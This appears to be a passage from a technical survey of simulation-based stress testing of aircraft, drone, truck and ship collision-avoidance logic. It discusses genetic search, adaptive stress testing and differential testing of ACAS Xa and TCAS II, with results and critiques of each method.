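In crossover, the algorithm pairs the winner with another parent, and each of the nine numbers has a 10 per cent chance of being swapped. In this example, only the heading is swapped, changing from 10 degrees to the other parent's 4. In mutation, each number has a 40 per cent chance of being multiplied by a random factor close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Here, mutation changes only ownship's vertical speed, the horizontal offset and the intruder's ground speed.

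The child joins the next generation, and the simulator also runs it 100 times. If 62 runs end in an NMAC, its fitness is at least 0.62, and it will probably become a parent. Many children have lower fitness than their parents and leave no descendants. Zou's basic search of ACAS Xu ran 30 generations of 100 encounters.

Mutation by multiplication leaves a vertical speed of zero at zero and almost never turns a climb into a descent, because the random factor would have to be negative. Crossover can supply a descent only if some encounter in the population already has one. A search therefore depends heavily on its random first generation, which may partly explain why larger populations often did better in the York experiments.

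The list also limits which failures the search can find. After the start, each aircraft flies straight except for random disturbances and its own avoidance manoeuvres. No choice of the nine numbers can produce an intruder that levels off halfway through the encounter or a crew that flies against its RA, so this search could not have found the reversal fault in TCAS II. Adaptive stress testing can produce more of these cases because it chooses what happens at every step.

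### Two sets of geometric rules

SVO uses an aircraft's velocity obstacle, the set of all velocities that would lead to a collision if the other aircraft kept its present course. It combines this set with the right-of-way rules of the air to decide whether a drone should avoid the other aircraft, hold its course or return to its route.

*Safety Validation of Sense and Avoid Algorithms using Simulation and Evolutionary Search* (Zou, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) tested SVO in two-dimensional encounters between two drones that both ran it. The search varied the encounter type (head-on, crossing or tail approach), the side the intruder came from, the crossing angle or sideways offset, and the speeds. Speeds ranged from 51.4 to 92.6 metres per second, based on the Global Hawk, a large military drone. The drones could avoid each other only by turning right at 2.5 degrees per second.

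The team began with three random searches of 250,000 encounters each, which found a total of nine collisions. In each collision, the intruder crossed from the left at about 46 degrees, with ownship near its top speed and the intruder near its lowest. The rules required the slow intruder to give way, but it could not turn fast enough.

The researchers then excluded this pattern and looked for others. They tested another 750,000 random encounters and found no collisions. They also ran three genetic searches totalling 750,000 encounters, each with a population of 500 encounters over 500 generations and a fitness of 1/(1 + d). Two found no collisions, while the third found many that were nearly identical.

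The scoring and selection rules encouraged this crowding. In the SVO study, an encounter's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its fitness. A miss by 1 unit of distance scores 0.5 and a miss by 50 units scores about 0.02, so the closer encounter is about 25 times as likely to be chosen. A few high-scoring encounters soon displace the rest, even if they lead only to near misses. The collisions in the third search were not very informative either, because the drones started too close together. The drones could have avoided every collision by turning at 3 degrees per second.

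In a second experiment, the team added random errors of about 5 per cent to each drone's measurements of the other's position and velocity. They also changed the genetic search to 50 generations of 5,000 encounters each, which kept the total at 250,000. Five random searches found no collisions outside the known patterns. Four of the five genetic searches found such collisions according to the 2014 paper, or all five according to the thesis.

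In a typical case, the intruder crossed at 51.7 degrees and held its course when it should have turned, because of measurement errors. With perfect measurements, it turned away in time. SVO chooses a manoeuvre using only the latest measured velocities, so a small error can change its choice. Random search found a similar case, in which the drones flew at 85.8 and 83.0 metres per second. The typical error at those speeds is about 4 metres per second, which is larger than the difference between them. The slower drone's logic therefore sometimes classified it as overtaking, and it turned when it should not have, which partly cancelled the other drone's avoidance.

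ORCA-3D handles several drones at once. For each neighbour, a drone calculates the smallest change in relative velocity that would keep the two apart and makes at least half of that change itself, so each neighbour rules out some of the velocities the drone could choose. Zou, Alexander and McDermid (2016), in *Testing Method for Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution*, looked for encounters in which ownship came within 20 metres of an intruder both horizontally and vertically. This is a loss of safe separation between small delivery drones, which is much less serious than a collision.

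An encounter could have up to ten intruders, and seven numbers described each one. The time to closest approach ranged from 10 to 30 seconds, the horizontal offset from 0 to 20 metres and the vertical offset from −20 to 20 metres. Ground speed ranged from 2 to 10 metres per second and vertical speed from −2 to 2, while the heading and the direction of the offset could take any value.

A failure that needs eleven drones is unlikely to occur in practice, so the team scored simplicity as well as danger:

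danger = 1 / (1 + p)

simplicity = 1 − (number of drones − 2) / 9

Here p measures how far outside the 20-metre limits ownship stayed at its closest point to any intruder. An encounter between four drones has a simplicity of 0.78. The genetic algorithm, NSGA-II, keeps the two scores separate and favours encounters that no other encounter beats on one score without doing worse on the other. It sometimes deletes an intruder to make an encounter simpler.

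A random search of 500,000 encounters found no loss of separation. The researchers concluded from this that ORCA-3D could very likely handle more than 11 drones. They then ran five genetic searches of 100,000 encounters each, and three of these found failures. The simplest failure involved only four drones: two intruders above ownship caused it to descend towards a third that was climbing from below.

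The two results are compatible. If 500,000 random encounters contain no failure, the failure rate among encounters drawn that way is probably below about six in a million, but failures can still exist. The four-drone case is also rather artificial, because the generator aims every intruder at ownship. The team used the number of drones as a rough guide to how likely an encounter is, but had no traffic data to check this.

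### A copy of ACAS Xu

The York team could not obtain the ACAS Xu code, so they wrote their own version from technical reports by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which developed the logic. They warn that they cannot guarantee their version's performance. Because their results come from a reconstruction of the optimised tables, a failure may be due to the reconstruction rather than to ACAS Xu.

*On the Validation of a UAV Collision Avoidance System* (Zou, Alexander and McDermid, 2016) describes a small search with 200 encounters in each of five generations. Each encounter was run 100 times, and the resulting 100,000 simulations took about five minutes on a laptop. Most of the worst encounters were tail approaches, in which the drones flew in nearly the same direction while one climbed and the other descended. These ended in a near mid-air collision in about 80 to 90 of every 100 runs, compared with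 fewer than five for a head-on encounter.

These encounters can begin early enough for a manoeuvre to help. In the invented parent in the table above, for example, the intruder would still be 550 feet above ownship after 25 seconds if ownship levelled off at the start.

Zou and colleagues suggest that, because the relative speed is low, the logic may rate the risk as low and give no advisory until a small disturbance brings the aircraft together, when it is too late to separate them. Uncorrected tau has a similar weakness in TCAS II. The team did not check this explanation against the entries in the table, and could not rule out an error in their copy or their simulator.

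### When guided search beats random search

In his thesis, Zou compared three ways of searching the ACAS Xu copy: random search, genetic search, and DIRECT, a deterministic method that divides the range of possible encounters into boxes and subdivides the most promising ones. DIRECT will eventually find the objective function's highest point if the function is continuous near it.

Zou ran each method five times on about 3,000 encounters. He then excluded the climbing and descending tail approaches by giving them a score of zero, and ran longer searches for other failures. The exclusion makes the objective function drop suddenly to zero at the edge of the excluded region. The table shows the highest NMAC rate found in each search, as a range over the five searches.

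| Search method | All encounters allowed | Known pattern excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 83–88% | not tried |
| Genetic | 92–97% | 97–99% |
| DIRECT | 95–98% | 84–88% |

When all encounters were allowed, every genetic search found a worse encounter than any random search did. In one random search, only 2 of the 3,000 encounters had an NMAC rate above 80 per cent, compared with 1,744 in one genetic search. The genetic searches were also faster, taking about 1,000 seconds rather than 1,700, because the simulator stops a run when an NMAC occurs.

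All three methods found the same weakness. Any of the five random searches would have been enough for a developer who only wanted to know whether it existed. The difference between the genetic algorithm and DIRECT is too small to matter here, since 100 runs of an encounter with a true rate of 95 per cent can easily give an observed rate anywhere from 91 to 99 per cent.

In the harder case the genetic algorithm clearly did better than DIRECT, which stalled at 88 per cent or less even though one of its searches used 292,691 encounters. The genetic searches in the table used 60,000 each, with a population of 1,000. Population size made a difference. Searches with only 100 encounters per generation reached just 88 to 95 per cent after 90,000 encounters.

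Zou concludes that the advantage of evolutionary search is in difficult cases, where the objective function is highly discontinuous. For ACAS Xu, this conclusion rests only on a comparison with DIRECT, because he did not run random search in the harder case. The evidence that genetic search beats random search on hard problems comes from SVO and ORCA-3D, where random search found nothing and some genetic searches succeeded.

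It is also doubtful that the failures in the harder cases were very new. In the ACAS Xu experiment, Zou excluded tail approaches with headings less than 15 degrees apart, and the genetic search then typically found failures at slightly more than 15 degrees. In the SVO study, the team excluded crossings between 45 and 51.2 degrees, and the typical failure with sensor errors was at 51.7 degrees. In both studies, the researchers had excluded too narrow a range of angles, and the algorithm found the same known problem just outside it. This helps developers learn how far a weakness extends, but it gives little evidence of whether the search can find an unrelated one.

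The comparisons use three to five searches per method, and the one for ACAS Xu does not count the simulations Zou used to tune the genetic algorithm by trial and error. Zou says it is not possible to show that the evolutionary approach is the best. He recommends it for early development, when finding faults quickly matters more than estimating how often they occur.

### Drone-testing competitions since 2024

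Researchers have since compared search methods in annual competitions. In a detailed simulator, entrants place boxes along a drone's route to make it fly dangerously close to them. The drone runs PX4-Avoidance, an add-on to the PX4 autopilot, which Khatiri et al. (2024) describe as widely used in the drone industry. Tessolve's slides *Model based UAV test case generation* (2025) identify the add-on's local planner as 3DVFH*, a hand-designed geometric method that steers towards open directions between obstacles. The boxes do not move, so these tests reveal more about search methods than about encounters between aircraft.

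The 2024 competition gave a test more points the closer the drone came to a box, then divided those points by the flight time and the square of the number of boxes. This combined danger and simplicity in a single score, whereas the York team had kept them separate.

The program that won both 2025 competitions did not use evolution. It generates random layouts, tries them in a simplified simulator that runs about ten times as fast as the full one, and sends only those that look dangerous to the full simulator (*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, 2025). A genetic algorithm usually runs a full simulation for every candidate.

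Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, replaced the simplified simulator with a neural network that predicts how close the drone will come to a box. With its help, 375 of 900 full simulations, or 42 per cent, brought the drone within 1.5 metres of a box. The rate was about 10 per cent for the 2,716 random layouts they used to train the network, but those layouts had a different and simpler route, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. The overall rate, including the training simulations, is 18 per cent.

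Shrinah and colleagues also scored their method under the 2024 rules, where it earned 57.8 points. CAMBA, an entry that mutates layouts while taking into account the resources simulation uses, earned 15.0. DeepHyperion-UAV, which evolves tests and keeps the best of each kind, earned 10.0. However, the new method had an advantage because its training simulations did not count towards the limit of 200 per route.

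The network predicted less reliably on unfamiliar routes. Its typical error was 0.5 metres on the training route but about 1.4 metres on two competition routes that passed through the area with boxes more than once. The larger error is almost as large as the 1.5-metre limit it was meant to predict, so the final check in the full simulator was still essential.

The 2025 and 2026 competitions also scored variety separately, which penalises the near-copies that filled some of the York populations. The 2026 rules distinguish variety in the layouts from variety in the resulting flights. Shrinah and colleagues' method ranked first of the four compared for layout variety on all three routes, but for flight variety it ranked third on one route and last on the other two. Many of its layouts looked different but made the drone fly in much the same way.

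## Adaptive stress testing: finding the most likely collision

The York team's genetic algorithms set how each encounter began and scored it mainly by how close the aircraft came to each other, so the search did little to favour plausible encounters over ones that would almost never happen. Adaptive stress testing (AST) influences what the aircraft do at every second, and among the paths that end in failure it favours those that are more likely under a statistical model.

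The method first appeared in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) give the full account in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. They belonged to the team that validated ACAS X, and they tested prototypes of ACAS Xa while the FAA was still developing it. Their main results therefore concern optimised tables and the rules around them, not the hand-written logic of TCAS II. They also describe a version of the method that compares two systems, searching for encounters in which one fails and the other does not.

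### Rewarding likely failures

A tester who controls a system's surroundings can almost always make it fail. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. No controller could avoid that collision, so finding it reveals little about the one being tested. They therefore look for the most likely path to a failure.

AST treats everything random in the simulation as a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's decision to turn. At each time step t, the simulation is in some state s, and a model gives the probability density p(x | s) of each possible disturbance x. The density of a whole path is the product of the densities at its steps. Among all paths that end in a failure, AST looks for the one that maximises

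p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T)

It does this by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward has three parts:

- a fixed bonus, zero or greater, if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC)
- −d if the encounter ends without one, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point
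- log p(x | s) at every earlier step

Because log a + log b = log(ab), the step rewards add up to the logarithm of the path's density. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the path with the largest sum also has the largest density. Lee and colleagues attribute this step to the convexity of the logarithm, but the logarithm is concave, and its curvature is irrelevant here because any increasing function would keep the paths in the same order.

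The table shows the effect with a bonus of zero. The near miss is invented. Both NMACs are from the study, but they started from different positions, so they were never candidates in the same search.

| Path | Density | Natural logarithm | Miss distance penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC after the aircraft cross in altitude | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −39.8 | none | −39.8 |
| NMAC after a fast turn and descent | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | −37.3 | none | −37.3 |
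| Near miss at 300 feet (invented) | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | −27.6 | −300 | −327.6 |

The NMAC with the fast turn ranks highest because its density is about 12 times that of the other NMAC. The near miss ranks below both despite its much higher density. These densities are useful for ranking paths but are not probabilities, so 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ is not the chance that the encounter will happen. Even the ranking is rough when paths differ in length, because each extra second multiplies the density by another factor. These two paths do differ, since the NMAC with the altitude crossing came after 36 seconds and the one with the fast turn after 48.

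Until the search finds an NMAC, miss distance affects the reward far more than likelihood does. With distances in feet, passing 10 feet closer raises the reward as much as making the path about 22,000 times more likely. Average total rewards in the study were roughly between −2,200 and −1,400, while the log-likelihoods for the two NMACs in the table are around −40. After the search finds an NMAC, only a more likely one can improve its best result. A short search may therefore reach an NMAC through unlikely manoeuvres and have little time left to replace them with more likely ones.

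The bonus must also be large enough that any NMAC scores higher than any near miss. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, achieve the same effect by heavily penalising every path that ends without a failure. For ACAS X, they make this penalty infinite and leave out the miss distance.

Koren and colleagues give two reasons for wanting the most likely failure. It shows engineers one way the system can fail, and it sets an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. That limit applies to each path separately. A million different paths, each a thousand times less likely than the most likely one, would together be a thousand times more likely than it. The limit also holds only if the search has found the true maximum and the model of the other aircraft is accurate. Koren and colleagues warn that AST can settle on a failure that is only the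 most likely among similar paths.

### Steering a sealed program with random seeds

The FAA supplied the ACAS Xa prototype as a compiled program. The testers could start it, advance it one step at a time and read its advisories, but could not inspect or set its internal memory. This made it hard for a search to return to a promising moment in an encounter and try something else from there.

In adaptive stress testing (AST), Lee and colleagues control the simulator's random numbers. A computer produces "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. At each step, AST passes the simulator a seed. The simulator uses it to draw the pilots' next actions from the encounter model, moves the aircraft, and returns the probability density of those actions, whether a near mid-air collision (NMAC) has occurred, and how far apart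 the aircraft are.

The program can return to the twentieth second of an earlier encounter by restarting the simulation and supplying the same first 20 seeds. This reproduces everything that happened, including what went on inside the sealed program. The list of seeds also fully records a failure, so the developers can replay it.

Choosing seeds at random produces ordinary behaviour often and extreme behaviour rarely, because the simulator still draws from the encounter model. However, two neighbouring seeds may produce completely different manoeuvres, so AST with seeds cannot make small adjustments as a genetic algorithm can, such as changing an intruder's heading from 10 degrees to 9. It can only keep a promising beginning to an encounter and try other continuations.

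### One round of the tree search

Lee and colleagues decide which beginnings to keep using Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play board games. The root of the tree is the start of the encounter. Each branch is a seed, and each node represents the sequence of seeds leading to it. In each round, the program simulates one full encounter.

The program starts at the root and follows the tree. At each node it either tries a new seed or reuses an old one. It tries a new one only if the number of seeds already tried there is less than

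k × N^α

where N is the number of earlier visits to the node. With the study's settings, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a node has about 25 branches after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000. Without such a limit, the program would pick a fresh seed almost every time and learn very little about any of them.

When it reuses a seed, the program takes the one with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

Here Q is the average total reward that has followed from this seed, n is the number of times the program has tried it, and c is 100. The square-root term favours seeds with few trials. Suppose the program has visited a node 100 times. One seed there has averaged −600 over 40 trials, and another has averaged −660 over 4. The square-root term adds 34 to the first average and 107 to the second, giving −566 and −553. The program chooses the second seed despite its worse average, because four trials give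 only a rough estimate of its value.

When the path goes beyond the edge of the tree, the program adds one node there and completes the encounter with random seeds. It then uses the total reward to update the averages at the nodes it passed through, and starts the next round at the root.

The best path usually includes some of these random seeds, which the tree does not store, so the program separately records the best complete path found so far. It returns that path at the end, whether or not the path contains an NMAC.

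AST searches for a single best path, but it scores each branch by the average of everything that followed. A branch that leads to one NMAC and many wide misses can therefore score lower than one that leads only to moderately close passes.

### The test of ACAS Xa

Lee and colleagues simulated encounters in which every aircraft carried the same ACAS Xa prototype and the units coordinated their RAs. Each aircraft was therefore the ownship for its own unit and an intruder for the others. The search influenced all the aircraft through the random seeds.

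| | Two aircraft | Three aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions | Drawn from an encounter model based on US radar data | Evenly spaced on a circle, all heading for the centre |
| Number of searches | 100 | 100 |
| Simulated encounters per search | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Longest encounter | 50 steps of one second | 50 steps of one second |
| Searches that found an NMAC | 18 | 25 |

Each search used a single starting position. The encounter model supplied the pilots' intended changes of speed, turn rate and vertical speed. Once a pilot began to follow an RA, the RA determined the aircraft's vertical movement, while the model still supplied its turns and changes of speed.

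The simulated pilots always complied with RAs, responding to the first after five seconds and to any later one after three. During the first delay they continued as they had intended, and during any later delay they kept following the previous RA. The sensors had no noise.

These assumptions make the system's task easier than it would be in service. Real crews sometimes ignore their RAs, as the Tupolev's crew did throughout the Überlingen encounter. This search could not have produced that behaviour, although AST could if the pilot model allowed it. Noiseless sensors also rule out failures that begin with a bad estimate of the intruder's position.

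The find rates, 18 and 25 per cent, do not measure how often ACAS Xa fails. The starting positions were already likely to lead to an NMAC, and each search had at least a thousand attempts to produce one. The two rates are not directly comparable either, since the starting positions and the number of attempts differ.

Another experiment compared AST with plain random simulation on 100 two-aircraft encounters. Tree search needs extra computation to choose its seeds, so both methods had the same running time rather than the same number of simulations. The largest time budgets were around 2,500 seconds per encounter on a laptop. AST found more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) as the budget increased, while random simulation found none at any budget.

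This is good evidence that guidance helps when the starting position is fixed, but random simulation can also find NMACs in ACAS Xa. Lee and colleagues cite a set of nearly six million simulated encounters in which a later prototype had an estimated NMAC probability of about 1.7 in 10,000. Random simulation is also the easiest method to beat, and the study does not compare tree search with a genetic algorithm, which had already outperformed random search in some of the York experiments.

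### How two aircraft still collided

Lee and colleagues sorted the two-aircraft NMACs by hand. They do not give the number of each kind, and most of the encounters had several causes.

In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to the first RA. In the example with density 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, one aircraft received an RA to climb, but by the time its pilot responded it was already below the other aircraft, so the climb took it towards that aircraft. ACAS Xa reversed the RAs, but the pilots needed another three seconds to respond, and the NMAC occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. The aircraft had also turned towards each other, which left less time to recover.

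This failure occurs because the geometry changes between the instruction and the response. EUROCONTROL's analysts had found that TCAS II can fail in a similar way, so optimised tables do not remove the difficulty. The ACAS X table allows for uncertain pilot delays, but the system still has to choose a direction while both aircraft's movements over the next five seconds are uncertain.

In other NMACs, a pilot flew the opposite way to the RA during the response delay before complying. ACAS Xa resolved most such encounters and usually failed only if the opposite manoeuvre was very aggressive.

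Fast turns caused trouble because they quickly shorten the time to closest approach. In the example with density 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, one aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended fast. The aircraft were almost head-on when they met, and ACAS Xa did not attempt a reversal.

The least informative cases involved two aircraft in level flight at different altitudes. Just before they passed, one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other, too late for any advisory to help. Lee and colleagues consider this even less likely than their model suggests. A traffic advisory would usually have warned real pilots about the other aircraft, but the simulated pilots did not react to these advisories.

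ACAS Xa could guard against such manoeuvres by alerting earlier, but it would then give more needless alerts. Lee and colleagues conclude that some of these NMACs are acceptable to avoid those extra alerts. This is a design judgement, and the search result is not enough to evaluate it without an estimate of how often each kind of encounter occurs.

Adaptive stress testing is designed to find likely failures, yet the study describes many of those it found as extremely rare. ACAS Xa may handle the more likely encounters well, leaving only unusual ones, or 2,000 simulations may have been too few to find the most likely failure from each starting position. The study does not distinguish between these explanations. It also does not report what would have happened in these encounters with ACAS Xa switched off, so the 18 NMACs may include some that the system failed to prevent and others that its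 advice caused.

### Three aircraft and conflicting instructions

The three-aircraft searches found many of the same problems, and the third aircraft usually made them worse. In one new kind of case, an aircraft had traffic closing from above and more traffic below. An NMAC occurred after 39 seconds, and Lee and colleagues doubt whether any satisfactory manoeuvre existed.

The most useful discovery was a fault in coordination. ACAS X and TCAS II both coordinate aircraft in pairs, using messages that restrict the other aircraft to the opposite direction.

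With three aircraft, the pairs can make incompatible choices. Suppose aircraft A is to pass above B, and B above C. B must stay below A and above C, so it receives conflicting messages. This is normally harmless, because B flies level while the others climb or descend around it. But if the third pair decides that C should pass above A, all three aircraft have conflicting messages and none has a clear direction.

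AST found several encounters in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages. The units then commanded the same vertical speed for all three, so the aircraft kept converging without gaining vertical separation. In the published example, an NMAC occurred after 38 seconds.

This path had a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the encounter in which one aircraft was trapped between two others. Both encounters used the same kind of starting position and lasted almost equally long, so the comparison is fairer than most. Once the three aircraft were heading for the same point, the coordination failure required far less unusual flying than the other encounter did. The densities do not measure how often three aircraft converge like that, and the circular starting arrangement does not come from traffic data.

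The ACAS X developers already knew about the fault when Lee and colleagues reported it, and both they and the TCAS developers were working on a solution. The search had therefore found a real design problem without being directed to it, which is better evidence for the method than a collision caused by a last-second dive. The problem lay in the coordination scheme that ACAS X shares with TCAS II, not in the optimised table.

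### Successors and the meaning of "likely"

Researchers have since applied AST to other aircraft systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* describes using AST with neural networks instead of tree search to test a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2023), in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, tested a system that had learned to keep aircraft apart. Katz and colleagues also mention uses on flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models.

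These wider uses exposed two weaknesses. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, AST tends to find failures that the system could not have avoided and to find the same types repeatedly. The repetition was serious in a study of a commercial self-driving truck.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested an autonomous truck's planning software, which uses a hierarchy of rules to choose a path and then refines it by numerical optimisation. In the simulation, a car cut in front of the truck. Adaptive stress testing (AST) added errors to the truck's perception of the car's position but did not control the car itself. At a distance of 50 metres, the typical error along the road was about 2 metres.

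The team compared AST with random simulation and with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which trains a generative model on the most dangerous error patterns found so far.

| Method | Test runs | Runs that ended in a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | no collisions |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

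AST and DiFS each had 1,000 training runs before this test. The 94.6 per cent is the success rate of a trained attacker repeating its attack on one scenario. For ACAS Xa, each search started from scratch at a new position, so the 18 per cent success rate is not comparable.

AST caused about 30 times as many collisions as DiFS, but nearly all of them followed a similar pattern. They were also much less likely under the error model than DiFS's collisions. If the values in the table are natural logarithms, the average gap corresponds to a factor of about 10⁶⁰⁰. AST had not found the most likely failure, even though its reward was designed for that purpose.

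The balance between the parts of the reward may explain this. In one tuning experiment, Warner and colleagues raised the penalty for a run without a collision from 1,000 to 10,000. The share of runs with a collision rose from 72 to 96 per cent, while the average log-probability fell from −2,124 to −5,360. But a penalty of 5,000 gave collisions in only 55 per cent of runs. Still, a very large penalty can train the program to cause collisions reliably, even by unlikely means.

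One advantage of repeated failures is that their common pattern is easy to extract. Warner and colleagues grouped 300 AST failures into three clusters and calculated a typical error pattern for each. These patterns caused collisions again when replayed in the same scenario and in similar ones, so engineers could study three patterns instead of 300 separate failures.

*Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) changes how tree search selects its final path in simulated road traffic. The search explores branches using an optimistic estimate of their value, but selects the final path using a cautious estimate. This is meant to produce more realistic collisions by avoiding those that score well only because of a few lucky trials.

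In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (November 2026), Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues tested a simple hand-written rule for ships that is closer to the rule-based logic of TCAS II. The rule calculates the time and distance of closest approach to each nearby ship. If both are below fixed thresholds and the ships are closing, it orders half throttle and a fixed turn to starboard. When several ships are a threat, it responds only to the one with the highest risk score.

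The search controlled two other ships by giving each up to five new waypoints, with a maximum course change of 30 degrees at each. It used a neural network with a memory of earlier observations, because it had access to only part of the simulator's state. After training on 100 traffic situations, it caused a collision in 68 of them.

Over five training runs, the network with memory averaged 66.8 per cent and a similar one without memory averaged 65.2 per cent. Individual runs varied by more than that difference, so memory had no clear effect on the average, although it made the results more consistent. Each run took about five or six days on 64 processor cores, whereas one of the timed searches of ACAS Xa took less than an hour on a laptop. But the trained network can attack many situations without a new search for each.

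Sitorus and colleagues then changed the rule so that the ship turned to port instead of starboard. The same network caused collisions in only 19 of the 100 situations. After further training against both versions of the rule, it caused collisions in 55. Most of the fall from 68 to 19 therefore came from testing the new rule with a network trained on the old one, but a developer who saw only those two figures might have concluded that turning to port was much safer.

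The ship study also defines likelihood more loosely. Lee and colleagues took the likelihood of each manoeuvre from a model fitted to radar data, and Warner and colleagues used an assumed upper limit on sensor errors. Sitorus and colleagues penalise sudden changes of course and reward courses that lead towards the ship under test, but they fit neither term to records of real ship traffic. Their search therefore finds smooth paths to a collision, which may not be common.

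## Searching for cases where one system fails and the other does not

Sitorus and colleagues first compared two versions of a ship's collision-avoidance rule using a search trained on only one of them, which made the other look much safer than it was. Differential stress testing instead searches two systems at once for encounters in which the aircraft have a near mid-air collision (NMAC) under the system being tested but stay apart under a second system, the baseline.

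In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched for failures of ACAS Xa that TCAS II version 7.1 avoids. Lee and colleagues later added the opposite search, for failures of TCAS II that ACAS Xa avoids. The results of this second search are the most direct evidence about the hand-written TCAS rules from an automated search. Comparing two systems also helps to separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones, such as a collision caused by a last-second dive that no system could counter.

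### Two simulators and one list of seeds

The method extends adaptive stress testing (AST) and uses the same tree search over random seeds. It runs two copies of the simulator, identical except that the aircraft carry the tested system in one and the baseline in the other. At each step, the search passes the same seed to both copies.

The aircraft therefore fly identically in both copies until the two systems give different advice. After that, the pilots respond differently, and the encounter model may draw different turns or speed changes from the same seed, so a difference in outcome can come partly from different flying and not only from the advice.

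The reward has five terms:

- a bonus B if the tested system's run ends in an NMAC
- −d₁ if that run ends without one, where d₁ is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point
- −B if the baseline's run ends in an NMAC
- +d₂ if the baseline's run ends without one, where d₂ is the closest distance in that run
- log p₁ + log p₂ at every earlier step, where p₁ and p₂ are the probability densities of the pilots' actions in the two runs

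Leaving likelihood aside, if the aircraft have an NMAC under the tested system but pass 1,500 feet apart under the baseline, the reward is B + 1,500. If neither system fails, but the aircraft pass 400 feet apart under the tested system and 3,000 feet apart under the baseline, the reward is 2,600. The failure therefore earns a higher reward than the near miss only if B is greater than 1,100. If both systems fail, the two bonuses cancel and the reward is zero.

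In ordinary AST, only likelihood counts once the search has found an NMAC. Here the d₂ term also raises the score as the baseline's miss grows wider, and a few feet of distance again outweigh a large difference in likelihood. The search can therefore favour a less likely failure that the baseline avoids by a wider margin, although Lee and colleagues describe the result as the most likely failure of this kind.

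A tester could run adaptive stress testing (AST) on one system and replay the resulting failures on the other. Lee and colleagues object that this search does not consider the other system, so it may mostly find failures that both systems share.

| | ACAS Xa fails, TCAS II does not | TCAS II fails, ACAS Xa does not |
|---|---|---|
| Starting encounters, one search each | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Paths returned, ten per search | 27,000 | 27,000 |
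| Paths with an NMAC | 28 | 39 |
| Starting encounters that led to them | 10 | 22 |

Each search simulated 3,000 pairs of runs. Searching for ACAS Xa failures from one starting encounter took three hours on a single processor, so all 2,700 encounters would have taken nearly a year. The simulated pilots always obeyed their RAs, after the same delays as in the earlier AST study. Lee and colleagues added a heavy penalty for paths in which a pilot accelerates hard against an RA, because the ACAS X developers already knew about those failures and wanted to see others.

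In the earlier test of ACAS Xa alone, 18 of 100 searches found an NMAC, compared with 10 of 2,700 here. The newer search used a later prototype (version 0.10.3) and the extra penalty, and it also required TCAS II to avoid an NMAC. Any of these changes could account for much of the drop.

### Four failures of the TCAS II rules

Lee and colleagues describe four of the 39 paths in which only TCAS II failed.

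In one encounter, two aircraft approach at right angles while converging in altitude. TCAS II issues resolution advisories for them to cross in altitude, then reverses both advisories shortly before they cross. The pilots need three seconds to respond, so the aircraft cross anyway and then move back towards each other's altitude. The near mid-air collision occurs 41 seconds into the encounter.

The original RAs would apparently have worked if TCAS II had kept them. Lee and colleagues suggest that the encounter was close to the boundary between crossing and not crossing, where a small change in the estimates reverses the chosen direction. They also blame the late first RA, which left little time for a difficult choice. ACAS Xa issued preventive RAs early, and the aircraft never crossed.

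A similar sequence appears in recorded traffic. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, replayed a US encounter in which an aircraft was descending and an unequipped intruder climbed towards it and then levelled off. TCAS issued the descending aircraft an instruction to descend through the intruder's altitude, reversed this to a climb, and then weakened the climb to a level-off. ACAS X issued a single level-off, slightly later than the first TCAS instruction. The aircraft did not come close to colliding, but the replay makes it less likely that the crossing and reversal are an artifact of the search.

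The double horizontal crossing shows the weakness of projecting aircraft paths as straight lines. Two aircraft converge while turning, and TCAS II at first only limits their vertical speeds, because it predicts they will pass safely. Once their tracks have crossed, it cancels the RAs. But the aircraft keep turning and their tracks cross again. One of them has tightened its turn, which shortens the time left. TCAS II issues new RAs too late to prevent an NMAC at 50 seconds. ACAS Xa uses a "do not descend" RA to keep the aircraft vertically apart as they cross.

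In the triple altitude crossing, two aircraft approach almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS II issues its first RAs just as they cross in altitude, so the pilots' responses five seconds later bring the aircraft closer again. TCAS II reverses the RAs, but the aircraft cross a second time before the pilots react. The pilots then follow the reversed RAs, the aircraft cross a third time, and the NMAC occurs at 40 seconds.

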